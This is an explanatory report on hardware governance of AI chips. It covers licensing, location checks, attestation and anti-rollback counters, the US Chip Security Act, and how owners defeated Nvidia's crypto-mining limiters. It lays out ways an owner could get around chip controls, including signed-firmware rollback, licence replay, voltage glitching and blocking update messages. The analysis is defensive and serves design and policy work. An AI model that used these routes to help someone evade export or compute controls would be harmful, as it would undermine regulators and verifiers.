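# Firmware rollback, hardware trojans and counterfeit parts in governed AI systems

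## Governed AI chips and the parts around the die

A governed AI chip has a built-in rule on its use or reporting that its owner should not be able to remove. The rule might keep the chip from running without a current licence, or make it report roughly where it is. Much of the interest in these chips comes from US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have still moved some there. A rule inside the chip would still apply after the chip leaves the country, when an export licence can no longer control it. Some researchers also hope rival states could use governed chips to check each other's compliance with a future agreement on AI.

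Attacking such a rule in the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, can take a specialised laboratory. But the die gets its code from outside and its power and signals from a board, and the verifier can match it to its records only through keys, serial numbers and paperwork. An owner who wants to escape the rule may get further by attacking these instead.

### What a governed chip would do

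Four functions recur in the proposals: the chip would run only under licence, report its location, count the computation it performs, and attest to its firmware, the low-level code that a chip or board component loads when it starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a scale from deployable today to speculative, and the ratings for these four functions differ widely.

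Hardware-enforced licensing is a long way off, and Ansari says it still needs research and development. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, described a version called offline licensing, in which a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work) drops to 1% of its performance when its licence lapses. Intel On Demand is a related commercial scheme in which Intel unlocks extra features in a processor.

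The H100, a data-centre GPU from the US company Nvidia, already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and power. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them, so Ansari judges them the weakest of three possible foundations for metering a chip whose owner is hostile. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have them.

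Servers at known places can already estimate a chip's rough location by timing how long its signed replies take to arrive. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses these delays together with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

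The most mature function is attestation, in which a device signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. The H100 already offers it to cloud customers who want proof that their data is going to a genuine GPU in a protected mode. Ansari distinguishes this commercial attestation, which a regulator could build on soon, from a kind that does not exist yet, which would hold against a state that had the chip in its own laboratory.

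The most ambitious design would combine all four functions. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed enclosing the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and everything outside the case. Anyone from the owner alone to a quorum of states could set the processor's rules. The processor would have to install a firmware update regularly, say every three months, or block the chip from operating. They acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security.

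### One H100, from die to server

An H100 die has 80 billion transistors and shares its package with stacks of fast memory. The package is mounted on a board with voltage regulators and a small memory for firmware and settings. In a common server layout, eight of these boards plug into a larger baseboard. The server maker then adds ordinary processors (the host), network cards, power supplies and a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. Many of these parts load their own firmware.

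When a GPU powers on, its first code runs from the die itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the boot sequence for Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small co-processor that checks firmware and holds keys, starts from the GPU's read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This makes the FSP the GPU's root of trust, the component whose code and keys the rest of the system trusts without checking them, and from which every other check begins.

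The next piece of firmware, the FMC, comes from the server's main memory, outside the GPU. The driver (the host software that operates the GPU) gives the FSP the FMC's address, along with a hash (a short fingerprint of the code), a public key and a signature. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the FMC, which then checks and starts GSP-RM, the larger body of firmware that manages the GPU while it works. This kind of start-up sequence, in which each stage checks the maker's signature on the next before running it, is called secure boot.

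Checking code against a key that arrives with it is not enough, since a forger could send a forged key too. The FSP must also confirm that the key is Nvidia's. RAND's report, in Ansari's summary, describes a root of trust anchored in keys that Nvidia fuses onto the GPU at manufacture, and the FSP presumably relies on these for that confirmation.

The owner's computer supplies the GPU's firmware at every start, so the owner chooses which signed version to offer. Some of the GPU's behaviour also depends on settings rather than code. The Linux kernel documentation lists the GPU's confidential computing mode and the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, among the settings that software can query and change without a firmware update. Their persistent values are stored in the InfoROM. A governance rule stored as a setting like these would be only as secure as the control over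 who can change it.

Secure boot works inside the machine and gives an outsider no information. Attestation provides that information. The H100 signs a report, and a trusted execution environment verifies it. This environment is a walled-off area of the host's processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025, GPU confidential computing, the family of features that includes the H100's attestation, did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. This was a large gap, because developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this support.

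The start-up chain also stops at the GPU and does not check the network cards, voltage regulators or management controller.

### When the owner is the attacker

Three parties have a stake in these checks. The maker designs the chip and holds the signing keys. The owner buys the chip and has physical possession of it. The verifier relies on the rule being in force, and may be a regulator, a treaty partner or the maker itself.

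The owner of a governed chip may be the attacker, whereas most computer security protects the owner. A bank, for example, uses secure boot to keep intruders out of its servers and wants to know if a check fails. An owner attacking a governed chip has no reason to report a fault that stops the chip from enforcing its rule. This owner can work on the hardware for as long as necessary, buy spares to practise on, and control the electricity, network and driver. The verifier is somewhere else and learns only what the chip sends or what an inspector finds.

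Nvidia designed the H100's protections to let several customers share a cloud safely, not for this situation. According to RAND's report, which Ansari quotes, they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Confidential computing generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Even under milder conditions, researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older confidential computing technology that creates protected areas on ordinary processors.

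Not every verifier can trust the chipmaker, either. Nvidia earns its money by selling chips, and under a treaty between rival countries, the chipmaker would be subject to the jurisdiction of one of them. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the guarantee processor to be fully open source, with a supply chain that all sides can monitor.

### Four routes around the die

Rolling back the firmware is the easiest way to get around a governed AI chip's controls. Rollback means installing an earlier version that lacks a later rule or fix. That version still has a valid signature, so a secure boot sequence that checks only signatures will accept it.

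An owner can also tamper with the board, either by swapping a component for one that behaves differently or by tapping the connection between two components with a bus interposer, a device that reads or changes the signals passing between them. Existing protocols let a server authenticate its components, but only those equipped to respond.

An attacker can also add a hidden function, called a hardware trojan, during chip packaging or board assembly, or later by intercepting a finished server on its way to the customer. The attacker is more likely to be a supplier, or a state with leverage over one, than the owner acting alone.

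The last route is to deceive the verifier without altering the governed chip. An owner might show an inspector a server full of dummy chips, register a copied serial number, or pass off an ungoverned chip as a governed one. The real chip can then be in another country even if every technical check on it still works.

### Why the number of chips matters

Freeing a handful of chips from their controls does little for anyone who wants to train a leading AI model, so the cost of freeing thousands matters more. Freeing *n* chips costs roughly *F* + *cn*, where *F* is the fixed cost of working out the attack and *c* is the cost of repeating it on each chip.

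Attacks on the silicon have a high per-chip cost, *c*. If a skilled team needed a week to open one chip and alter its circuits, ten thousand chips would take it about 190 years, not counting time lost to ruined chips. Ansari calls such attacks economically implausible at scale even for highly capable states, and considers supply-chain compromise more dangerous because a backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage spreads to the entire production run. Firmware flaws scale similarly. Finding one may be expensive, but exploiting it on each further chip costs about as much as copying a file.

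Board-level attacks fall between laboratory and supply-chain attacks, and tend to be overlooked when only those two are compared. A technician has to open every server, so *c* is not zero, but if the job needs only a cheap part and half an hour, a determined owner can do it ten thousand times. A laboratory attack can also scale if many chips share a secret, because extracting it from one chip compromises them all. This is a good reason for a maker to give each chip its own key.

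### Ansari's three tiers of adversary

Writers on AI governance often call hardware "tamper-proof" without saying who might tamper with it. Ansari addresses this by dividing attackers into three tiers, each with its own realistic attacks and standard of protection.

| Tier | Adversary | Realistic attacks | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Modified firmware where secure boot is weak; disguised workloads; flaws in licence checks | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
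| 2 | Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions | Reading keys from a chip's power use or emissions; fault injection, a brief disturbance that causes a useful mistake; both on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| 3 | States with semiconductor laboratories | Circuit editing and probing on a few chips; supply-chain compromise on many | Leave evidence that someone can later detect |

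Existing techniques can in principle handle the first tier if the maker applies them properly. The second tier is harder to handle than some designs assume. One published proposal spreads thousands of security blocks across the die, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that a block this small has room for the defences that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to add.

Against states, Ansari settles for detection instead of absolute resistance. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors make it hard for a country to divert nuclear material unnoticed, though not impossible to divert it. If a state attacks its own governed chips, the attack should leave traces that inspection, cross-sections of sample chips or inconsistencies in a registry can reveal.

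This is a sensible standard for declared data centres that inspectors can enter. It is much weaker for a smuggled chip, because evidence of tampering is useless when nobody can find the chip. It is also weaker against attacks that go around the die. An owner who rolled back the firmware could restore the current version before the inspectors arrive, leaving nothing to find unless the device keeps a record that the owner cannot erase. A trojan from the factory breaks no seal, because it was there before the seal was applied. The tamper response in the design by Petrie and colleagues would solve part of the problem, though only for what is inside the enclosure. When someone interferes with the enclosure, it wipes the key with which the chip signs its statements, so the verifier would notice without a visit that the chip had stopped sending signed statements.

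### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some of this by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In July 2026 its backers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this step a new escalation in the technology rivalry with China. The last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, approved it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

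The Act was not yet law on 7 December 2026, but its prospects are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate over the preceding weekend to pass the export-control measures without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Scott said on 7 December that he was confident the measures could pass that month, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

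The Chip Security Act defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic on-site audits and inventories. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The Commerce Department would choose among these options and have up to a year after enactment to require one that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. It would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, so it could not wait for new chip designs.

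An exporter could therefore comply without selling any governed chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. A company attestation is a firm's statement about its own chips, not a statement signed by a device. On inspections, Rehman objects that "periodic" is not "random", and that an owner with notice can move things before the auditors come. The bill does not extend to licences that switch chips off. An earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left performance throttling to a later feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

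Even so, in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that when the technical measures came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to summaries of the article by Newsroom America and Bot Mutiny (*Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026).

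Foster's recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence, especially since he is trying to pass a bill. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) points to demonstrations of delay-based location checks on H100s. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations reply that the technology first needs validation at global scale, which is hard to obtain without deploying it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence against smuggling and diversion, as *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported. Nvidia gave no start date, but its announcement makes it hard to argue that country-level tracking cannot be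 built.

The defence bill would not settle whether tracking works on an owner who is trying to defeat it, which is the harder part of the dispute. The prototypes and Nvidia's tool show only that a cooperative customer's chips can report their location, not what happens when the customer alters the firmware, or keeps the registered servers in place and smuggles others. The bill's sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof" in a March 2026 letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office.

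Foster wants to go further. His original 2025 plan, as he described it to Reuters, included preventing chips from starting up without a proper licence. He intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

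## A licence delivered by firmware update

A licence requirement like the one Foster wants might be possible without new chips. Chipmakers already send their customers firmware updates, and an update could make a chip stop working without a licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, described a minimal version of offline licensing that works this way. Petrie, who later co-wrote the guarantee-processor proposal, estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months, and that chips with common security features could have a working version within a year.

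### What the chip checks

A licence in this design is a small file that lists its own ID number, the chip it applies to, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the signal that paces the circuits) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. The regulator signs the file with its private key.

After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. It then makes four checks:

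1. The chip ID in the licence must match the chip's own ID. Otherwise an owner could use one licence on thousands of chips.
2. The licence ID must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, so that the same licence cannot work twice.
3. The allowance must be a reasonable number, for example not a negative one.
4. The signature must match the regulator's public key. The firmware contains this key, and the chipmaker's signature on the firmware stops the owner from substituting another.

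A chip without a valid licence reports an error, requests a licence and does not compute. If it finds a valid one, it records the licence ID as used and adds the licence's allowance to a usage meter, which counts down as the clock ticks. At zero, the chip halts and checks for the next licence. Owners could store several licences in advance to avoid interruptions.

A meter could instead count energy or data transfers, for example. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which is easy to specify in a regulation. A cycle count doesn't show what kind of work a chip is doing, but this design only has to turn the chip on or off. Petrie therefore expected it to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining.

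An owner might tamper with the signals the meter reads, so Petrie proposes taking several readings and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. The firmware must also check the meter often, ideally as part of an operation the chip cannot work without. Petrie says less about protecting the halt itself, because that depends on how the chipmaker builds it.

The regulator would decide who gets a licence, because a chipmaker might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. The chipmaker could still deliver the files through its existing servers. For machines with no internet connection, the owner could collect the chip IDs and email them to the regulator.

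### From firmware to silicon

The design is still a proposal. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) restated it in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report based on an August 2024 workshop, and called research on licensing AI chips "nascent". One of their open questions is whether existing secure boot is good enough to protect a licence from the chip's owner.

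Petrie and Aarne (2025) kept periodic authorisation by firmware as a quick option in *Part II* of their study of hardware guarantees. They noted that it would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer, and that outside auditors may struggle to confirm what the firmware on a proprietary chip does. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) then moved the licence check into the silicon, because a physical attack on a single weak point might defeat the firmware version. This is the design with thousands of small security blocks that Ansari doubts.

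### Old firmware, valid signature

Chips sold before the update shipped with firmware that has no licence check and carries the chipmaker's genuine signature. If the owner can reload that firmware after the update, the chip runs without a licence, and the regulator's keys and the meter have no effect.

*Ratcheting*, a page of Nvidia's developer documentation, notes that secure boot alone does not prevent such a rollback. Attackers already use rollback on other equipment. *TID-216*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes how the hacking group BlackTech downgraded firmware to exploit old vulnerabilities, then moved from companies' smaller foreign subsidiaries into their headquarters.

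The usual defence is an anti-rollback counter, a stored number that can only rise and that sets the oldest firmware a device will accept. Nvidia calls its version ratcheting. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes how it works on Jetson Orin, a line of small computers for robots and similar devices. Each software component carries a software version number. The chip keeps a hardware version number, typically in fuses, which software can burn from 0 to 1 but nothing can change back. At start-up the device compares the two:

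- If they are equal, the component is current and the device loads it.
- If the software number is higher, the component is new. The device loads it and burns fuses until the hardware number matches.
- If the software number is lower, the component is old and the device stops booting.

One-way fuses make a poor counter. In ordinary binary, going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means changing two 1s back to 0, which a fuse cannot do. The counter has to burn another fuse for every step, so 32 fuses can count only to 32, while 32 bits of ordinary memory can count past four billion. Jetson Orin has 128 fuses for its main counter, and too few left over to give every later component its own counter. Nvidia therefore lists the minimum versions of those components in a configuration file and uses the 128 fuses to stop anyone rolling back the file.

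A chip can also have the fuses without using them. Jetson Orin, for example, does not raise the main counter until someone burns a separate opt-in fuse.

For the H100, Petrie relied on Nvidia's product brief, which lists rollback protection and key revocation among the functions of a device called the CEC. The CEC checks the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may start from it. Petrie inferred that the H100 has secure memory for a counter, but could not tell how much of it was free. The protection described in the brief covers the firmware that the CEC checks. The host computer supplies other GPU firmware at every start, and a licence check placed in that firmware would need rollback protection too.

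Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that on HGX Hopper systems, the eight-GPU baseboards, rollback to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" for customers using confidential computing with version 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that a counter blocks the older versions, or merely that Nvidia will not help a customer who installs one. A regulator could rely on the restriction only if a counter enforces it.

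### Why attestation must report the counter

A chip can run one version of its firmware and still accept older ones. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips to which AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia have contributed, treats the running version and the oldest acceptable version as separate numbers. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, which covers the microcontroller that works alongside Caliptra's core, gives the example of a device that runs version 10 with a minimum of 7. The gap exists so that whoever deploys the firmware can try a new release before giving up the old ones.

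The gap is a problem for a verifier because the chip could correctly report that it is running version 10, and the owner could still load version 7 an hour later. Petrie therefore wants the chip to attest to its counter as well as its firmware, and suggests that chipmakers add the counter's value to the attestation report if it isn't already included.

Caliptra already does this. In version 2.0 of its main specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), the device's certificates include the number in the fuses, the firmware version, and the state of another fuse that disables rollback protection. Under the anti-rollback specification, manufacturers must never burn this fuse on production devices, but the main specification allows a vendor to burn it if another component on the board handles rollback. A verifier would have to check for that case, since the protection would then depend on a part outside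 the chip.

### A fuse for every licence

The same problem arises with the record of used licences. If the chip keeps this record in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory, use up a licence, and then restore the copy, erasing the record of its use. Security engineers call this a replay attack. Signing the record does not prevent it, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

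Petrie's preferred solution is to record licences in spare fuses, which nobody can restore to an earlier state. A chip might have tens or hundreds of these. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a licence for 10^15 cycles lasts about 6.8 days. With 64 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, the chip can run for about 436 days. After that it has nowhere to record another licence, and must either stop for good or risk accepting an old one.

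Five years of continuous running takes about 2.7 × 10^17 cycles. For 64 licences to cover that, each would have to allow 4.2 × 10^15 cycles, a little over four weeks' use.

| Spare fuses | Running time with 10^15-cycle licences | Allowance per licence to cover five years | Duration of each such licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 436 days | 4.2 × 10^15 cycles | 28.5 days |
| 128 | 871 days | 2.1 × 10^15 cycles | 14.3 days |
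| 255 | 4.8 years | 1.05 × 10^15 cycles | 7.2 days |
| 2,000 | 37 years | 1.3 × 10^14 cycles | 22 hours |

Counters of these sizes already exist, though their makers intended them to track firmware versions. Caliptra requires its counters to reach at least 64, Jetson Orin's main counter reaches 128, and Microchip, a US chipmaker, documents one with 255 bits. The last row is Petrie's own figure from the 2025 paper, for security blocks that receive a new licence every day for five years.

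Larger allowances slow enforcement. If a regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, a chip that had just started a four-week licence would run for four more weeks. The owner might also have hoarded licences. Petrie suggests that the regulator could require attested proof that the chip has used its existing licences before it receives more.

The table is also optimistic because a chip in Petrie's firmware design loses the rest of its current licence whenever it powers off. A server switched off once a week would use up 64 fuses in 64 weeks, however large the allowance. Fuses also sometimes fail to register as burned, so CHIPS Alliance recommends using three for each step of a counter to preserve the count if one fails. At that rate, 64 fuses would record only 21 licences, enough for 143 days.

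A chip without enough fuses could request a licence each time it starts. Each request would include a random number, and the regulator would sign a reply valid only for that number. An old reply would be useless, so the chip would need no record of past licences. Petrie's 2025 design works this way, with random numbers so long that the chance of one matching a previously licensed number is about 1 in 10^25, even with a million chips over five years. After a power cut, however, a data centre would need a new reply from the regulator for every chip before it could resume work.

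### Flawed releases and unwilling owners

A counter blocks only firmware older than its current value. Suppose version 5 has a flaw that lets the owner skip the licence check, and version 6 repairs it. A chip whose counter stands at 3 can still install version 5 and keep running it for as long as the owner avoids version 6. Petrie accepts that a single flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on such chips.

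Petrie mostly responds with ways to prevent or find flaws. The chipmaker should test each release thoroughly, outside researchers should attack the design, and a bounty programme should pay people who report flaws privately. Regulators could add an incentive by relaxing export controls on chips in which nobody finds a serious bug. Once a flaw is public, the chipmaker would repair it and tell owners to update and raise the counter.

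The last step works for owners who want to comply. An owner who is using the flaw has a strong reason to ignore the instruction, and no longer needs new licences, so the threat of withholding them has no effect. A regulator might notice if licence requests for a registered chip stopped, but would not notice a smuggled chip for which no licence had ever been requested.

The faster people find firmware flaws, the more often the counter has to rise. Over a five-year life, a counter with 64 steps allows roughly one increase a month. CHIPS Alliance expects device makers to use its counters "sparingly", and the sample configuration in its anti-rollback specification gives some components only eight steps, or one every seven and a half months. When the steps run out, the device still rejects the versions it has already ruled out, but it cannot rule out any more. If AI tools speed up the search for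 firmware bugs, the steps will run out sooner.

The counter also works only if the code that enforces it is sound. MITRE's catalogue includes a 2021 case in which the security company Positive Technologies reported flaws in a Diebold Nixdorf device that let an attacker bypass its anti-rollback mechanism and install firmware with known vulnerabilities. A well-timed voltage glitch can have a similar effect by making the signature check pass when it should fail.

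Owners of existing chips could also refuse the licensing update. Petrie suggests that governments compel them to install it, where the law allows. Otherwise, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, could make the update a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners would prove compliance by having the chip attest to its raised counter. These incentives should work on a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but someone who bought smuggled H100s and expects no warranty has little reason to comply. New chips are easier to bring under licensing because the manufacturer can install the firmware and raise the counter before selling them.

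Even a willing owner has a good reason to delay, because once the counter rises, the device cannot return to the previous firmware if the new version turns out to be faulty. MITRE's *MID-030* compares two ways of timing the increase. The device can raise the counter automatically once the new firmware has loaded successfully, which leaves an attacker no time for a rollback but also prevents the user from returning to the last version that worked. Alternatively, the device can wait for a secure message from a management service confirming that the new version has no identified faults. During that wait, both the user and an attacker can still load the old version.

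An owner trying to evade a rule can exploit the second method by blocking the message, since the owner controls the network. If the chip keeps working while it waits, the owner can use the old firmware indefinitely. Making the chip refuse to work until the message arrives would remove the benefit of blocking it, but a network failure could then stop a data centre full of compliant chips.

Automatic increases are therefore safer for the verifier, and they still leave owners some remedy. The chipmaker can give the old code a new version number, sign it and release it again, but the owner has to wait for the chipmaker to do so. If the old code lacked the licence check, the chipmaker would also be giving owners a valid way around the rule.

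### Leaked and cancelled keys

Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could write unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds, so that one stolen key is not enough. In the 2025 design, different batches of chips could also use different keys, which would limit the damage from a theft.

The chipmaker's signing key is just as sensitive. An attacker who had it could sign firmware that has no licence check and give it any version number, so the counter would not block it. A dishonest employee could bypass the licence check without stealing the key, by inserting a backdoor into an official release.

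Chips can cancel a compromised key by burning a fuse. Intel's *AN 933* describes this for the Stratix 10, a chip whose circuits customers can configure. Burning a key's fuse makes the chip reject everything signed with that key, and Intel also uses this to protect against rollback. Caliptra has separate fuses for cancelling keys and for counting versions. It allows up to four vendor keys of its main type, so a vendor can cancel very few before running out.

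Cancelling a key, like raising a counter, protects only the chips on which someone has burned the fuse. A smuggler who has firmware signed with a stolen key will not install the update that cancels that key.

### Recovery rules written for a trusted owner

Many of these protections come from general computer security, which aims to protect the device's owner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guidelines on protecting and recovering firmware, Special Publication 800-193, in 2018. They require a device's update mechanism to be able to prevent unauthorised updates to an earlier, authentic version that has a security weakness. Caliptra's specification cites this requirement and meets it with the counter, by requiring Caliptra to refuse firmware whose number is too low even if the signature is valid.

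NIST's wording leaves room for authorised rollback. The 2017 draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* suggests that a device might allow rollback only when a user is physically present. It also says that an administrator at the machine could install an earlier version on a device that does not otherwise allow rollback. Requiring physical presence is a sensible safeguard against malware, which cannot press a button on the server, but with a governed chip the person at the machine may be the attacker. The draft acknowledges that such a feature leaves devices open to rogue administrators, and treats the extra protection those devices would need as out of scope.

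Some computers detect corrupted firmware and automatically restore a backup copy. The draft warns that the backup may be the same version the attacker exploited, so the machine could go through repeated attacks and recoveries. The owner of a governed chip might also corrupt the current firmware on purpose so that an older backup is restored. A governed chip should therefore check backups against the counter too. The draft also recommends keeping a copy of the attacked firmware where practical, because overwriting it can destroy evidence.

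Caliptra keeps a running measurement of every version of its own firmware that has run since the device's last cold boot. A verifier can use this to check whether a known bad version was among them. But the owner can reset the measurement by turning the power off.

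## Nvidia's limits on mining cards

Nvidia has already tried something close to Petrie's proposal. In February 2021 it began selling a gaming GPU that slowed down when used to mine cryptocurrency, and later that year it sold a mining GPU with most of its other functions disabled. Buyers soon had good reasons to want both limits gone, and their efforts to remove them continued into November 2026. The record of those efforts is probably the longest public one of what happens when a maker restricts GPUs that its customers possess.

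### The RTX 3060 and the secure handshake

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by using computers to guess the answer to a puzzle. Each guess requires a calculation called a hash, so miners rate a GPU by its hashes per second. Nvidia wanted to stop miners from buying up its gaming cards, so it designed the GeForce RTX 3060 to halve its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Without the limit, the card computes about 50 million hashes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, so the limit would have held it to about 25 million.

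On 18 February, Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo said the limit was not just in the driver. He said a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware) would prevent anyone from removing the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

Less than a month later, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter. Driver 470.05, a test version for developers and Windows testers, contained internal development code that let the card mine at full speed in some configurations. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card relied on signature checks to reject altered software, and this driver had Nvidia's genuine signature. The handshake therefore accepted the driver, because it could verify where a driver came from but had no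 way to check whether it enforced the limit.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware quickly found working copies on other websites. Removing the file did not invalidate its signature, so the cards still accepted copies from elsewhere. Smith expected that miners could use the driver indefinitely because it also had no expiry date. An anti-rollback counter would not have stopped miners who skipped later updates.

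The RTX 3060 was at first better protected against rollback than the H100 would be under Petrie's scheme. Every earlier driver for the card included the limiter, as Smith told a reader, so owners had no unrestricted version to go back to until Nvidia released one by mistake.

The mistake helped only some miners. The driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some of its other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer, which is often narrow in mining machines. For miners who could use the driver, Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day.

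### Later versions of the limiter

In the summer of 2021 Nvidia put a second version of the limiter into most of its new gaming cards. A third version followed in 2022, on the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB model of the RTX 3080. Miners tried to bypass these versions, with mixed results. Cibean reports in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that one program that promised full speed in early 2022 was malware.

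In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining software company, restored full speed on most of the limited cards. An RTX 3080 Ti went from about 80 million hashes a second to more than 110 million. Miners had probably recovered part of the loss by then, if Nvidia had held this card to half speed as it did the RTX 3060. Tom's Hardware reported that NiceHash soon reached 90% of full speed on the third version of the limiter. The second version had lasted about a year before it was broken, and the third less than six months.

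NiceHash revealed little about its method. The May release worked only for Ethereum's mining algorithm, so it may have disguised the work from the limiter instead of switching the limiter off. Disguise would not defeat Petrie's licence, which does not depend on what the chip is computing.

The second version may still have done much of what Nvidia needed. By the time it failed, Ethereum's price had fallen to half its peak, and most cards would have needed nearly a year of mining to pay for themselves. Cibean noted that Ethereum was also due to stop using miners that year. The limiter only had to last as long as the mining boom, while a rule on AI chips would have to hold for as long as the chips remained useful.

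### A mining card with the A100's die

Nvidia also sold cards for miners. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, used the same GA100 die as the A100, then Nvidia's top data-centre GPU. Tyson reported its October 2021 price in *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (2021). Ethereum mining needs fast memory, so Nvidia didn't limit the memory speed but restricted most of what other buyers would want.

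*All GB/s without FLOPS*, an owner's review from October 2023, measured the effect. The card could use only 8 GB of memory. It performed 0.39 trillion 32-bit multiply-add operations a second, fewer than a GPU from 15 years earlier. Most scientific and AI software depends on these operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third. Data moved between the card and its computer at 0.85 GB a second, and the NVLink connection to other GPUs did not work.

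Nvidia had imposed these limits partly through firmware and driver settings, which hid memory and slowed calculations. It had also burned fuses at the factory to permanently disable some of the processor cores and other parts of the die. The circuit board was almost identical to that of a 40 GB A100, but Nvidia had left some components off. Without them, only four of the card's 16 data lanes worked, and the NVLink contacts were unconnected.

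The reviewer could not tell whether firmware or fuses slowed each lane, but thought modified firmware was impossible "for the foreseeable future" because the card checked firmware for Nvidia's signature. Less than three years later, owners could bypass the firmware limits.

### The software unlock

By July 2026, owners were using a modified driver that raised the usable memory of 8 GB cards to 64 GB and that of a 10 GB version to 40 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. The change required no soldering, and owners could reverse it.

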